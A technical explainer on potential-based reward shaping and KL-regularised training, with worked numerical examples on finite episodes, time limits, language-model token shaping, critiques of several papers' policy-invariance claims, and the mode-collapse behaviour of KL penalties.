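The converse limits what an engineer can guarantee before knowing the task, but other bonuses can still leave the best policy unchanged in some tasks. A bonus of 2.6 instead of 3, for example, would have done so for the looping agent. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, and potential shaping is only part of that set. But an engineer has to know how the task works to check whether any other bonus belongs to the set, and an engineer who knows enough to check might not need shaping.

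Partial knowledge of the transitions does not necessarily allow other shaping terms. The 1999 proof assumes that nothing is known about the transitions, so its counterexamples can include agents that jump across a grid in one move. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, rule out such moves. They require only that wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them. Under that condition, bounded potential shaping is still the only added term that preserves the optimal policies for every task reward and every set of transition probabilities that fits the known facts. So an engineer who knows that the task is a grid, but not where the walls are, still needs a potential.

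Their analysis also suggests a way to test reward code. A potential-based term must give the same discounted total on any two routes with the same start, end and number of steps. Suppose an agent is two steps from the goal. With the old bonus of 3, stepping towards the goal and back earns 3, while stepping away and back earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the bonus fails the test. With the potential of −3 times the distance, both routes earn 1.14. An engineer can run this comparison on logged rollouts. A single mismatch larger than a rounding error proves that the term is not potential-based, but a few matches are only weak evidence that it is.

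### Choosing the potential

Any potential leaves the best policy alone, but some make it much easier to find. The ideal choice is the optimal value function V*, the highest expected return available from each state. The shaped task then has an optimal value of zero everywhere, and the expected reward for a single action is

E[R + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

This is zero for the best action and negative for all others. In the looping example, V* is 10 one step from the goal and 9 two steps away. Entering the goal earns 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, and stepping away earns 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. Even an agent that considered only its next reward would enter the goal. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain the benefit of shaping using a "reward horizon", roughly how far ahead an agent must look to tell from the rewards which action was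 right. With V* as the potential, the reward horizon is one step.

Engineers don't know V* before training, so they approximate it. Klassen describes two potentials from the 1999 paper. In the simpler task, the agent crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 per step. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Since each attempt moves the agent about 0.8 squares closer to the goal, the potential is −distance/0.8, where distance is the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the goal. For example, the potential is −10 when the agent is eight squares away.

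In the harder task, the agent must collect four flags in order before going to the goal, which makes five subgoals. The potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals reached and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed. With t = 40 and two flags collected, the potential is −20. The 0.5 treats the agent as halfway to its next subgoal. This is a safe form of milestone bonus, but the state must record which flags the agent has, because the potential can depend only on the state. According to the paper's abstract, such potentials can substantially reduce learning time.

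A distance that ignores obstacles can be a bad approximation. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents with PPO on two 9 × 9 grids. In one, a line of lava with a single gap separates the start from the goal, and stepping into the lava ends the episode. In the other, a wall replaces the lava. The agents saw only a window of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares. The potential was based on either the straight-line distance to the goal or the shortest path around obstacles. The table shows success rates averaged over all of training, with ten runs per condition.

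| Task and window | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On the lava grid, unshaped agents mostly failed because they could not find the gap. The shortest-path potential led them to it because the shortest path runs through the gap, while the straight line often points into the lava. The advantage of the shortest-path potential over no shaping was barely statistically significant with the larger window (p = 0.0499) but clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). On the wall grid, unshaped agents already did well, so they had little to gain from shaping.

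The same study tested a progress bonus that used the straight-line distance but did not penalize agents for moving away. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned either task. When the distance was written as a potential instead, all ten runs with the larger window learned the wall task and seven of ten learned the lava task. Both rewards used the same information, so the difference came from the form of the reward.

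Another option is to have a model supply the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does this, and notes that the ranking of policies stays the same even if the potential is wrong. A wrong potential can still waste training time, but this approach seems better than having a language model write whole reward functions, as Wang and colleagues did, because a mistaken bonus can also change the goal.

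### Shaping as a first guess

For some learners, potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting with different estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved this for Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). After each step with reward r, the learner moves one entry by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

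One learner starts with zeros in its table and receives shaping rewards. A second learner receives no shaping rewards but starts with Φ(s) as its estimate for every action in state s. Given the same experiences, both make the same updates throughout training.

Suppose both learners in the repaired example step away from the goal. The shaped learner's error is −2.4 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −2.4. The other learner's is 0 + 0.9 × (−6) − (−3) = −2.4. The term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) enters the shaped learner's calculation through the reward and the other learner's through the table. Equal errors produce equal updates, so the tables still differ by exactly Φ(s), and the same argument applies at the next step.

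The learners also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state. Greedy, ε-greedy (usually the highest-valued action, occasionally a random one) and softmax (higher-valued actions more often) selection all do this. The result extends to Sarsa and other temporal-difference methods, which also update estimates from one step to the next. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it holds for neural networks, where an update for one state also changes the estimates for others.

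With a table, an engineer can fill in the potential at the start and skip the shaping code. The equivalence also explains why V* is ideal, since the table then starts with the true value of every state. It also explains why a poor potential can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that in tasks without randomness, a learner whose estimates start too high can find the goal in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the task, but if they start too low, the time can grow exponentially. The potential of −3 times the distance gives an estimate of −3 where the true value is 10. It increases towards the goal, which helps, but its overall level is a poor guess.

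Policy-gradient methods such as PPO behave somewhat similarly. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value V(s) of each state, and uses those estimates to judge actions. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show what happens if the critic has correctly learned the shaped value V − Φ:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The shaping cancels out of the training signal once the critic is accurate, so it can help or hurt only before then. In practice the critic may stay wrong, particularly if, as in the grid experiments, it cannot see the position that determines the potential. Many PPO implementations also rescale rewards during training, which makes the cancellation only approximate.

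### What the theorem does not promise

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) describes the theorem as a statement about the fixed point of training, not the rate of convergence. The optimal policies stay the same, but a bad potential can delay learning them for any length of time and steer exploration away from useful states. For example, a potential based on straight-line distance can lead an agent into a dead end and then penalize every step back out.

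Even a sensible potential can make learning fail. On Khabibullaev and Dandekar's wall grid with the 5 × 5 window, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task, while all ten unshaped runs did. The failed agents went in loops until time ran out. One possible cause was the small reward for standing still that comes with a negative potential. Raising the potential by 1 turned that reward into a penalty, but two of ten new runs also never learned. The cause remains unknown, and with so few runs the failure rate is uncertain.

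The theorem also doesn't guarantee good behaviour during training. In the first 500,000 training steps on the lava grid with the 7 × 7 window, 53% of episodes with the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 22.5% without shaping, even though stepping into lava was never the best policy under either reward. A physical robot could break during training despite a guarantee about the eventual best policy. The lava result is partly due to how the potential treats the end of an episode, which the next section covers.

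Most training runs also stop before reaching an optimum, so two potentials with the same optimal policies can still produce quite different policies by the time training ends. Engineers should compare shaped and unshaped runs on task success at the intended stopping point.

### Direct and potential-based shaping on a running robot

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested the two forms of shaping on a much larger problem. They trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run by controlling its ten leg joints. The baseline reward encouraged the robot to match a commanded speed and turning rate, and penalized jerky movement, high torque, joints near their limits and falls.

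The team then added three common hints: keep the torso upright, keep the body 0.6 metres high, and keep the legs symmetrical and pointing forward. In the direct version, the robot received each hint's value as a reward at every step. In the potential-based version, the hint's value was the potential, and the robot received only the change in that value between steps. Any reward that depends only on the state can be converted this way. The team tuned the weights for each version, trained ten runs per condition with PPO, and compared the results on the baseline reward alone.

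All three conditions reached similar performance within 1,000 training iterations. The potential-based runs learned slightly faster and finished slightly higher, though the team calls the difference marginal. They also varied less, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline. Robots trained on the baseline alone often fell in fast turns. They ran with their legs turned inward, probably because this helped them avoid falling early in training. Both kinds of shaping corrected the gait.

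The two methods differed most clearly when the team trained with one hint at a time and varied its weight from a tenth to ten times the tuned value. Potential-based shaping worked well over most of this range. With direct shaping, large weights made the robots pursue the hint and run worse. The upright-torso reward harmed running the most, since a runner naturally leans and sways.

This was not an exact test of the theorem. Training was unstable with γ in the shaping formula, so Jeon and colleagues used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) there and kept γ = 0.99 for the rest of training. They acknowledge that this gives up strict policy invariance. We can calculate how much:

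Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is proper potential shaping, and the remainder is a direct reward at 1% of full strength. If a hint stayed at 1 forever, the remainder would total 1, while the direct version would total 100. The remainder is small even at ten times the tuned weight, which probably explains much of the robustness. But the approximation could matter in a task whose own reward is small.

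The robots ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with direct shaping, almost exactly the 0.6-metre target. With potential-based shaping, they ran at 0.639 metres and earned more of the baseline reward. If the target was only a hint to help the robot learn to stand and run, the potential-based result is better. If the robot has to fit under something, the height limit belongs in the task reward, because a potential-based term cannot enforce it.

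## Checking the shaping guarantee in finite episodes and language models

In the last section's proof, the shaping rewards over T steps add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the first term vanishes as T grows. Real episodes end, sometimes after a few steps, so γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the agent's total reward and can be large enough to change which policy is best.

### Endings with different potentials

Suppose a delivery robot can end its episode in one step, either by handing over a parcel at the door for a reward of 10 or by leaving it at the gate for a reward of 8. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and a learned potential assigns 0 to the robot's current state and a higher value to the gate than to the door.

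| Ending | Task reward | Potential | Total with this potential | Total with potential 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 10 | 1 | 10.9 | 10 |
| Gate | 8 | 5 | 12.5 | 8 |

The gate yields the higher total reward whenever its potential exceeds the door's by more than about 2.22, because 0.9 times the difference is then more than the door's 2-point advantage in task reward. Grzes (2017) fixes this in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* by giving every end state a potential of zero.

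The original theorem doesn't have this problem, because it treats a finished task as a state in which the agent stays forever. Each further step there would add γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T), and the discounted sum of these amounts is −γᵀΦ(s_T), which exactly cancels the leftover term. Training code stops at the end of the episode and never adds these amounts, so the leftover term remains unless Φ(s_T) is zero.

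Giving all endings the same non-zero potential can still change which policy is best if γ is below 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot can reach the gate in one step or the door in three. Without shaping, the door is slightly better, at 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 against 8. If both endings have potential 5, the end potential adds 4.5 to the gate's return and about 3.6 to the door's, which makes the gate better. An engineer who raises a potential by a constant should therefore leave the end states at zero.

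The correct rule can still mislead an agent early in training. If the potential is negative in every non-terminal state, any ending brings a positive immediate reward of −Φ(s), even when the agent has just stepped into lava. This gives no policy an advantage over the whole episode, but dying looks rewarding to an agent with poor estimates of future rewards. That probably contributed to the many early lava deaths in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments. If the potential is positive, every ending, including success, reduces the reward by Φ(s). *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* deals with this by keeping the potential below 0.9 in a task whose goal is worth 1, so the final step always earns at least 0.1.

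### Time limits and mismatched discounts

Many training runs cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, the square beside it has potential 5, the starting square has potential 0, and there is no discounting. Entering the goal earns a total of 1. If the code doesn't set the potential to zero when time runs out, waiting beside the goal until the cutoff earns 5. With a limit of 100 steps and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, waiting still earns about 1.8, but at γ = 0.9 it earns almost nothing. This error matters most in short episodes with little discounting.

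The right treatment depends on why the limit exists. In a timed game, running out of time is a real ending, so its potential should be zero, and the agent needs to know how much time remains. In other tasks, the limit only restarts the simulation. The algorithm should then add the critic's estimate of what the agent would have earned by continuing. In the shaped task an accurate critic estimates V(s_T) − Φ(s_T), so the potential should stay in place:

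γᵀΦ(s_T) + γᵀ[V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] = γᵀV(s_T)

Setting the potential to zero here would introduce an error instead of removing one.

Another mistake is to use one discount factor, γ_F, in the shaping formula and a different one, γ, for the agent's returns. As on Jeon and colleagues' running robot, this adds an ordinary reward at every step, in this case (γ_F − γ)Φ(s′). The effect was small on the robot, but it can be much worse in language-model training, where γ is usually 1. If someone copies γ_F = 0.99 from a robotics project and the potential is around 0.5, the reward falls by about 0.005 per token, or about 5 over a 1,000-token response. That is a length penalty five times as large as a typical reward for a correct answer. With a potential around −0.5, it becomes a length bonus of the same size.

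### Potentials that change during training

Engineers may want to improve a potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this can be safe if the shaping reward has the form

F = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s)

where Φ_k is the version in use when the agent is in s, and Φ_{k+1} is the version in use when it arrives in s′. The next step subtracts Φ_{k+1}(s′), so the terms still cancel and the total is −Φ₀(s₀). In Bahrpeyma's statement of the theorem, the potentials must be bounded in tasks that never end, and finite episodes need a fixed terminal potential, normally zero. Each potential must also be known when the agent acts, so it can't depend on what happens later.

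The shaping terms don't cancel if the potential function changes between the agent's arrival in a state and its departure. If the agent receives credit for a potential of 2 on arrival and the code subtracts 5 on departure, the agent loses 3 points. This can easily happen in algorithms that store and reuse experience. Bahrpeyma warns against updating only the arrival term of a stored step. Recomputing both terms with the current potential is sound, because each version of the potential then defines an ordinary fixed-potential problem with the same optimal policies. The vision-language project does this whenever it retrains its potential. But the learner still has to adapt to a changing reward, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will adapt well.

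### Why arbitrary advice cannot become a harmless potential

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to use any bonus b(s, a) as advice without changing the best policy. Their 2015 method learns a changing potential that depends on the action as well as the state, and moves it towards

Φ(s, a) = −b(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this shows what the agent receives once the potential has settled:

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = b(s, a)

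The shaping reward equals the original bonus, so it encourages any looping that the bonus did. The team believed that starting the potential at zero would prevent this.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake in the 2015 proof. An action-dependent potential changes Q(s, a) by −Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before choosing an action. The proof adds back the initial potential, which is zero. They show that the agent must add back the current potential, because the initial value is correct only for the first state and action.

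To test this, Behboudian and colleagues used a 2 × 2 grid with γ = 0.3, a reward of 1 for entering the goal, and bad advice that gave a bonus of 1 for moving away from it. An agent that receives this bonus directly can get a return of 1/(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 1.10 by stepping away from the goal and back forever, which is more than the 1 for entering. Agents trained with the 2015 method did not converge to the best policy, even with more exploration, while those trained with the corrected method found it. But when the advice was good, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

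The team's alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns Q from the task reward and learns the advice separately. It chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a), where ξ falls from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes. Φ is subtracted because it accumulates the negative of the advice. In their tests, agents found the best policy despite bad advice and learned faster with good advice. The comparison somewhat favors the method, since the team chose how quickly ξ fell separately for each kind of advice. In the small grid, the best settings were 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so an engineer who doesn't know whether the advice is good would have to guess. Still, any schedule that brings ξ to zero eventually removes the bias.

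### Shaping over a whole response

For a language model, the state is the prompt x plus the tokens written so far, and each new token is an action. The episode ends with the finished response y. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards for all the tokens add up to

Φ(x, y) − Φ(x)

If the potential of a finished response is zero, every response to the same prompt receives the same total shaping reward, −Φ(x). Group-relative advantages subtract the group's mean, so this constant cancels. If Φ(x) is 0.4, for example, rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become 0.6, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.4, but the advantages stay the same.

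If the finished response has a non-zero potential, Φ(x) still disappears but Φ(x, y) remains as an extra final reward. Suppose the two correct responses have final potentials of 0.2 and 0.9, and the two wrong ones 1.5 and 0.1. Without the constant Φ(x), the totals are 1.2, 1.9, 1.5 and 0.1, so the first wrong response scores higher than the first correct one. Although the extra score is called a potential, it has the same effect as adding the output of a second reward model.

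A response-level shaping term is either useless or not policy-invariant in general. An engineer can check which case applies by adding up the logged shaping rewards for each of several responses to the same prompt. With γ = 1 and a fixed potential, proper shaping gives every response the same total. If the totals differ, the term can influence which response training favours.

### Shaping individual tokens

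Shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns different credit to different tokens or steps. For example, Φ might estimate the chance of a correct answer. During a failed solution, it might start at 0.6, stay there after the first step, drop to 0.1 after a mistaken second step, and end at 0. The shaping rewards are then 0, −0.5 and −0.1. Their total is −0.6, the same as for every response to this prompt, but most of the penalty falls on the mistaken step. The usual form of GRPO loses this information because it gives every token in the response the same advantage.

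PPO can use it. PPO commonly computes a token's advantage from the critic's errors at that token and all later ones:

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Here δ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count. As Khabibullaev and Dandekar showed, shaping cancels out of each δ once the critic has shifted by Φ. A similar calculation covers a critic C that has not yet learned the shift:

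r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γC(s′) − C(s) = r + γ[C(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [C(s) + Φ(s)]

The right-hand side is the error for the unshaped reward when the critic is C + Φ. Shaping therefore gives PPO the same advantages as adding the potential Φ to the critic's estimates, much as it changes the starting values in a table of Q-values.

This equivalence also requires the potential after the last token to be zero, because implementations set the critic's value there to zero. Otherwise γΦ(x, y) stays in the last error as an extra reward, and the formula passes part of it back to earlier tokens. The potential's effect also depends on λ. At λ = 1, the sum reduces to the actual future task reward minus (C(s_t) + Φ(s_t)). Φ(s_t) is the same for every possible next token, so it can make the updates more or less noisy but doesn't change their average direction.

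Normalising the rewards can also break the cancellation. If the code subtracts an average from each step's reward before summing, it subtracts that average 20 times from a 20-step response but only 5 times from a 5-step one, which adds an unintended length term to the total.

### The reasoning-quality bonus

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a reward model to judge how well organised, efficient and sound a model's reasoning is. They then used it in GRPO with the reward

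R = v × (1 − α + ασ)

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, σ is the reasoning score squeezed between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1. The team claims that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

The proof defines the potential of a partial response as v times its reasoning score, sets the potential of the prompt to zero, and adds up the shaping rewards. The total, γᵀ times the bonus on the finished response, is the leftover term that must be zero for the theorem to hold. The proof then applies the Bellman argument for endless tasks without accounting for the end of the response. The potential also isn't a function of the current state, because it contains v, which depends on tokens the model has not yet written.

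The claim is false. Two correct responses with reasoning scores of 0.5 and 0.9 are both optimal if only correctness counts, but with the bonus they earn 0.90 and 0.98, so only the second can be optimal. But if the checker is deterministic and the model could learn to answer every prompt correctly, any policy that is optimal with the bonus is still optimal for correctness, because even the worst correct response earns more than any wrong one.

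Real models can't answer everything correctly, and for them the bonus can favour lower accuracy. A policy that is right 80% of the time with a score of 0.5 earns 0.72, and one that is right 75% of the time with a score of 0.9 earns 0.735. Since every correct answer earns between 0.8 and 1, the policy with the highest reward must still have at least 80% of the accuracy of the most accurate policy available.

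In practice, accuracy rose. With the bonus, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 31.8% on science and general reasoning tests and 24.2% on mathematics tests, compared with 27.9% and 20.4% without it. So the bonus may well be worth using, but as a second evaluative reward, because Zhang, Li and colleagues wanted it to rank correct solutions by the quality of their reasoning, which no policy-invariant term can do at the optimum.

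### The length-prediction potential

In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how much of a response is left. Its output is close to −1 when many tokens remain and approaches 0 near the end. They suggest using this output as a potential, so that a token earns a positive shaping reward when it brings the predicted end closer.

They state the assumptions that the reasoning-quality proof leaves out. The potential must be zero at the end of the response, the shaping formula and the returns must use the same discount factor, and the potential function must stay fixed. They note that under these conditions, shaping doesn't favour short responses at the optimum. Someone who wants shorter responses needs to add an actual length term to the reward.

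The discount condition is easy to violate, because the predictor has a discount factor of its own, which we can call g. It learns to satisfy, on average,

Φ(s) = −(1 − g) + gΦ(s′)

If an engineer puts g into the shaping formula, each token receives gΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which averages 1 − g. This is fine if training also discounts rewards by g. But training usually adds up rewards without discounting, so a 2,000-token response with g = 0.999 receives a bonus of about 2, and a term meant to be neutral rewards longer responses. Using γ = 1 in the shaping formula avoids this, whatever value of g the predictor uses.

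Zhang, Yang and colleagues advise training the predictor first and then freezing it, because the length it predicts depends on the policy, which changes during training. This is stricter than Devlin and Kudenko's result requires. If the potential changes only between batches, and the code scores each response with a single version, every response to a prompt in that batch still gets the same total shaping reward. Freezing is simpler, though, and it keeps changes in the potential from shifting the critic's training target. It is unknown whether the potential speeds up learning, since the team used the predictor only to control and forecast the length of responses from already trained models.

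### Potentials scored by a language model

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* has a language model divide a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress towards the current one from 0 to 1. The paper claims that using these scores as a potential cannot change the best policy, however wrong they are. Its proof assumes γ < 1 and a task that never ends, so that γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero, but the tasks it describes do end.

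The paper supports the proof with a calculation on a task with three states. Moving forward twice reaches the end and earns a reward of 1 on the second move. The other action gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to the start. With γ = 0.9, the best policy has a value of 0.9. When every state has a potential of 1, the reported value is 0.71, which equals 0.9 + 0.81 − 1. The 0.81 is there because the end state kept its potential of 1. The best policy was the same under all four potentials tested, but the task has only one ending, so the test could not detect shaping that leads the agent to choose the wrong ending.

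The guarantee can fail even in this task if the potentials are different. If the end state has a potential of −2 and the other two states have 0, finishing is worth 0.9 − 0.81 × 2 = −0.72. Moving one step forward and back forever is worth about −0.47, so the best policy never finishes. The paper's own scores can't be negative, but its claim covers any bounded potential. Non-negative scores could still break the guarantee in a task with two endings, like the robot's door and gate.

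In the published algorithm, the shaping terms also fail to cancel when the agent completes a subgoal. The algorithm scores the new state against the old subgoal when the agent arrives, and against the next subgoal when it leaves. If the agent has just picked up a key, the state may score 1 for "get the key" and 0.1 for "open the door". The difference of 0.9, discounted for the time taken, stays in the total as a milestone bonus. The agent could earn this bonus again if a new plan brought back an easy subgoal. Scoring the state against the next subgoal both times would restore the cancellation.

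The team ran its only reinforcement learning experiment with shaping turned off because scoring every step with a 14-billion-parameter model on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks.

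## What a KL penalty does to the target of training

Unlike a potential-based term, the KL penalty penalizes different responses by different amounts, and engineers add it to change the optimal policy. The new optimal policy spreads its probability over many responses, in proportions we can calculate exactly, instead of always producing a highest-scoring response.

### The optimum and a worked example

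Take a single prompt and write r(y) for the reward of output y. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with y sampled from π. The best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

To prove this, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward:

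r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z

Substituting this into J cancels the terms in π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β D_KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum.

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference model almost always writes A.

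| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |

At β = 0.5, a policy that always wrote C would get a reward of 2 minus a KL penalty of 0.5 × log 100 ≈ 2.30, for a total score of −0.30. The reference model scores 0.11 with no penalty, so always writing the best output scores lower than not training at all. The optimal policy scores β log Z ≈ 0.37.

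At the optimum, every output has the same reward after the penalty. C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.63, because it has become 26 times as likely, which leaves 0.37. A has a reward of 0, but training has made it less likely, so its penalty is -0.37 and subtracting it also gives 0.37. If the penalty is part of the reward, all the group-relative advantages on this prompt are then zero and training stops changing the policy. Real training rarely reaches this point, partly because a network uses the same parameters for every prompt and can't set each distribution separately.

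### Which habits carry over

Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

If B and C both had a reward of 1, the exponential would be 1 and B would stay nine times as likely as C at every β. At β = 0.25, B would have a probability of 77.3% and C 8.6%. As β approaches zero, A's probability approaches zero, B's approaches 90% and C's approaches 10%.

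When the reward gives two outputs the same score, the trained model therefore keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for them. This is useful when the reference model makes grammatical sentences more likely. But if the reference model repeats a popular myth nine times as often as it corrects the myth, and the reward measures only politeness, the trained model will do the same.

Even when the reward favours the correction, the correction becomes more likely than the myth only if its reward is higher by more than β log 9, or about 2.2β. This threshold is 0.22 at β = 0.1 and 2.2 at β = 1. An output that the reference model would never write keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

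*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tests this prediction in a small simulation. One group of outputs had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of −4.05. A rarer group had a reward of 1 and a log reference probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the trained policy will prefer the rarer group when β is below 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132. In the simulation, the policy preferred the common group at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10.

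### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence for each output, and the optimal policy is the posterior. In the worked example, the prior odds of C against A are 1 to 90. At β = 0.5, the evidence multiplies them by e⁴ ≈ 54.6, which gives posterior odds of about 0.6 to 1.

This interpretation separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of producing it. Reinforcement learning is one method, and sampling from the reference model and discarding unacceptable outputs is another. If a chatbot must never swear, the target is the reference model's distribution with all swearing removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. A reward of 1 for clean text and 0 for swearing gives almost the same target when β is very small. But with no penalty at all, any mixture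 of clean outputs is optimal, including one sentence repeated forever.

Korbak and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning without a divergence penalty has produced repetitive or less fluent text in tasks from translation to code generation. They also observe that methods that minimise the divergence from a target without reinforcement learning do about as well as the standard method, reinforcement learning with the penalty. They conclude that the standard method succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises a reward.

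Proponents of the Bayesian view also acknowledge that it is incomplete. It doesn't explain why the average reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, and it offers little help in choosing β. The second gap seems more serious, since β determines how strongly each point of reward counts as evidence. At β = 0.001, one point from a checker multiplies an output's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰, which no checker is reliable enough to justify. At such settings, the prior hardly matters except between outputs with equal rewards.

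### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

One of the main reasons for using the penalty is to keep the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a formal guarantee that if the reference model assigns every output a non-zero probability, so does the optimal policy. This follows from the formula, because exp(r/β) is never zero.

But a non-zero probability can be too small to matter. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model and differ by 0.1 in reward. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, the better output becomes 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. In practice, the model will never produce the other output, even though it is nearly as good. This collapse is the correct solution to the problem the engineer set, so more computing power or a better algorithm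 will only make the model collapse sooner.

When two answers earn the same reward, the target of training keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model. A mathematics checker that gives every correct answer 1 therefore leaves a rare correct solution as unlikely, relative to a common one, as it was before. If the common solution was a million times more likely, users will almost never see the rare one. Lowering β can't help, because β only changes how much differences in reward matter.

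GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to raise the reward of good outputs that the reference model rarely writes. The engineer sets a threshold for "good" and picks as an anchor z the good output with the highest reference probability. Every good output y then receives

r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Suppose B and C both have a reward of 1 and β is 0.5. B is the anchor, so it keeps its reward of 1, and C's reward rises to 1 + 0.5 log 9 ≈ 2.10. The higher reward exactly offsets C's lower reference probability, and both end up with a probability of 29.8%. The team reports better quality and more diversity in language models and in models that design molecules. The threshold must be chosen carefully because the method treats every output above it as equally good. With the original rewards of 1 and 2 and a threshold of 1, B and C would again be equally likely, although C is better.

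Other researchers attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the divergence. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, which averages over the trained policy's outputs. A forward KL, D_KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's outputs and is reputed to preserve variety. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that reinforcement learning loses diversity because it implicitly minimises a reverse KL to its target, and so concentrates on some likely regions of the target at the expense of others. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) think researchers have overlooked alternatives to the reverse KL. They note that training often raises a model's accuracy on a single attempt but lowers Pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts.

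GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a sufficiently flexible model can match the target with either divergence, and that a forward penalty also changes the target. Its optimum is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-output example at β = 0.5, this gives about 22% to A, 4% to B and 73% to C. That is more concentrated than the reverse-KL optimum at the same β, and two outputs with equal rewards still keep their reference ratio.

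The two sides may be explaining different things. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the reverse-KL optimum makes a correct answer more likely on every prompt where the reference model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so pass@k should rise for every k. If pass@k falls on the training prompts, the model has not reached the optimum, and the cause must be either how the model was fitted or the lack of a KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues instead explain why a model that solves a problem might solve it in only one way.

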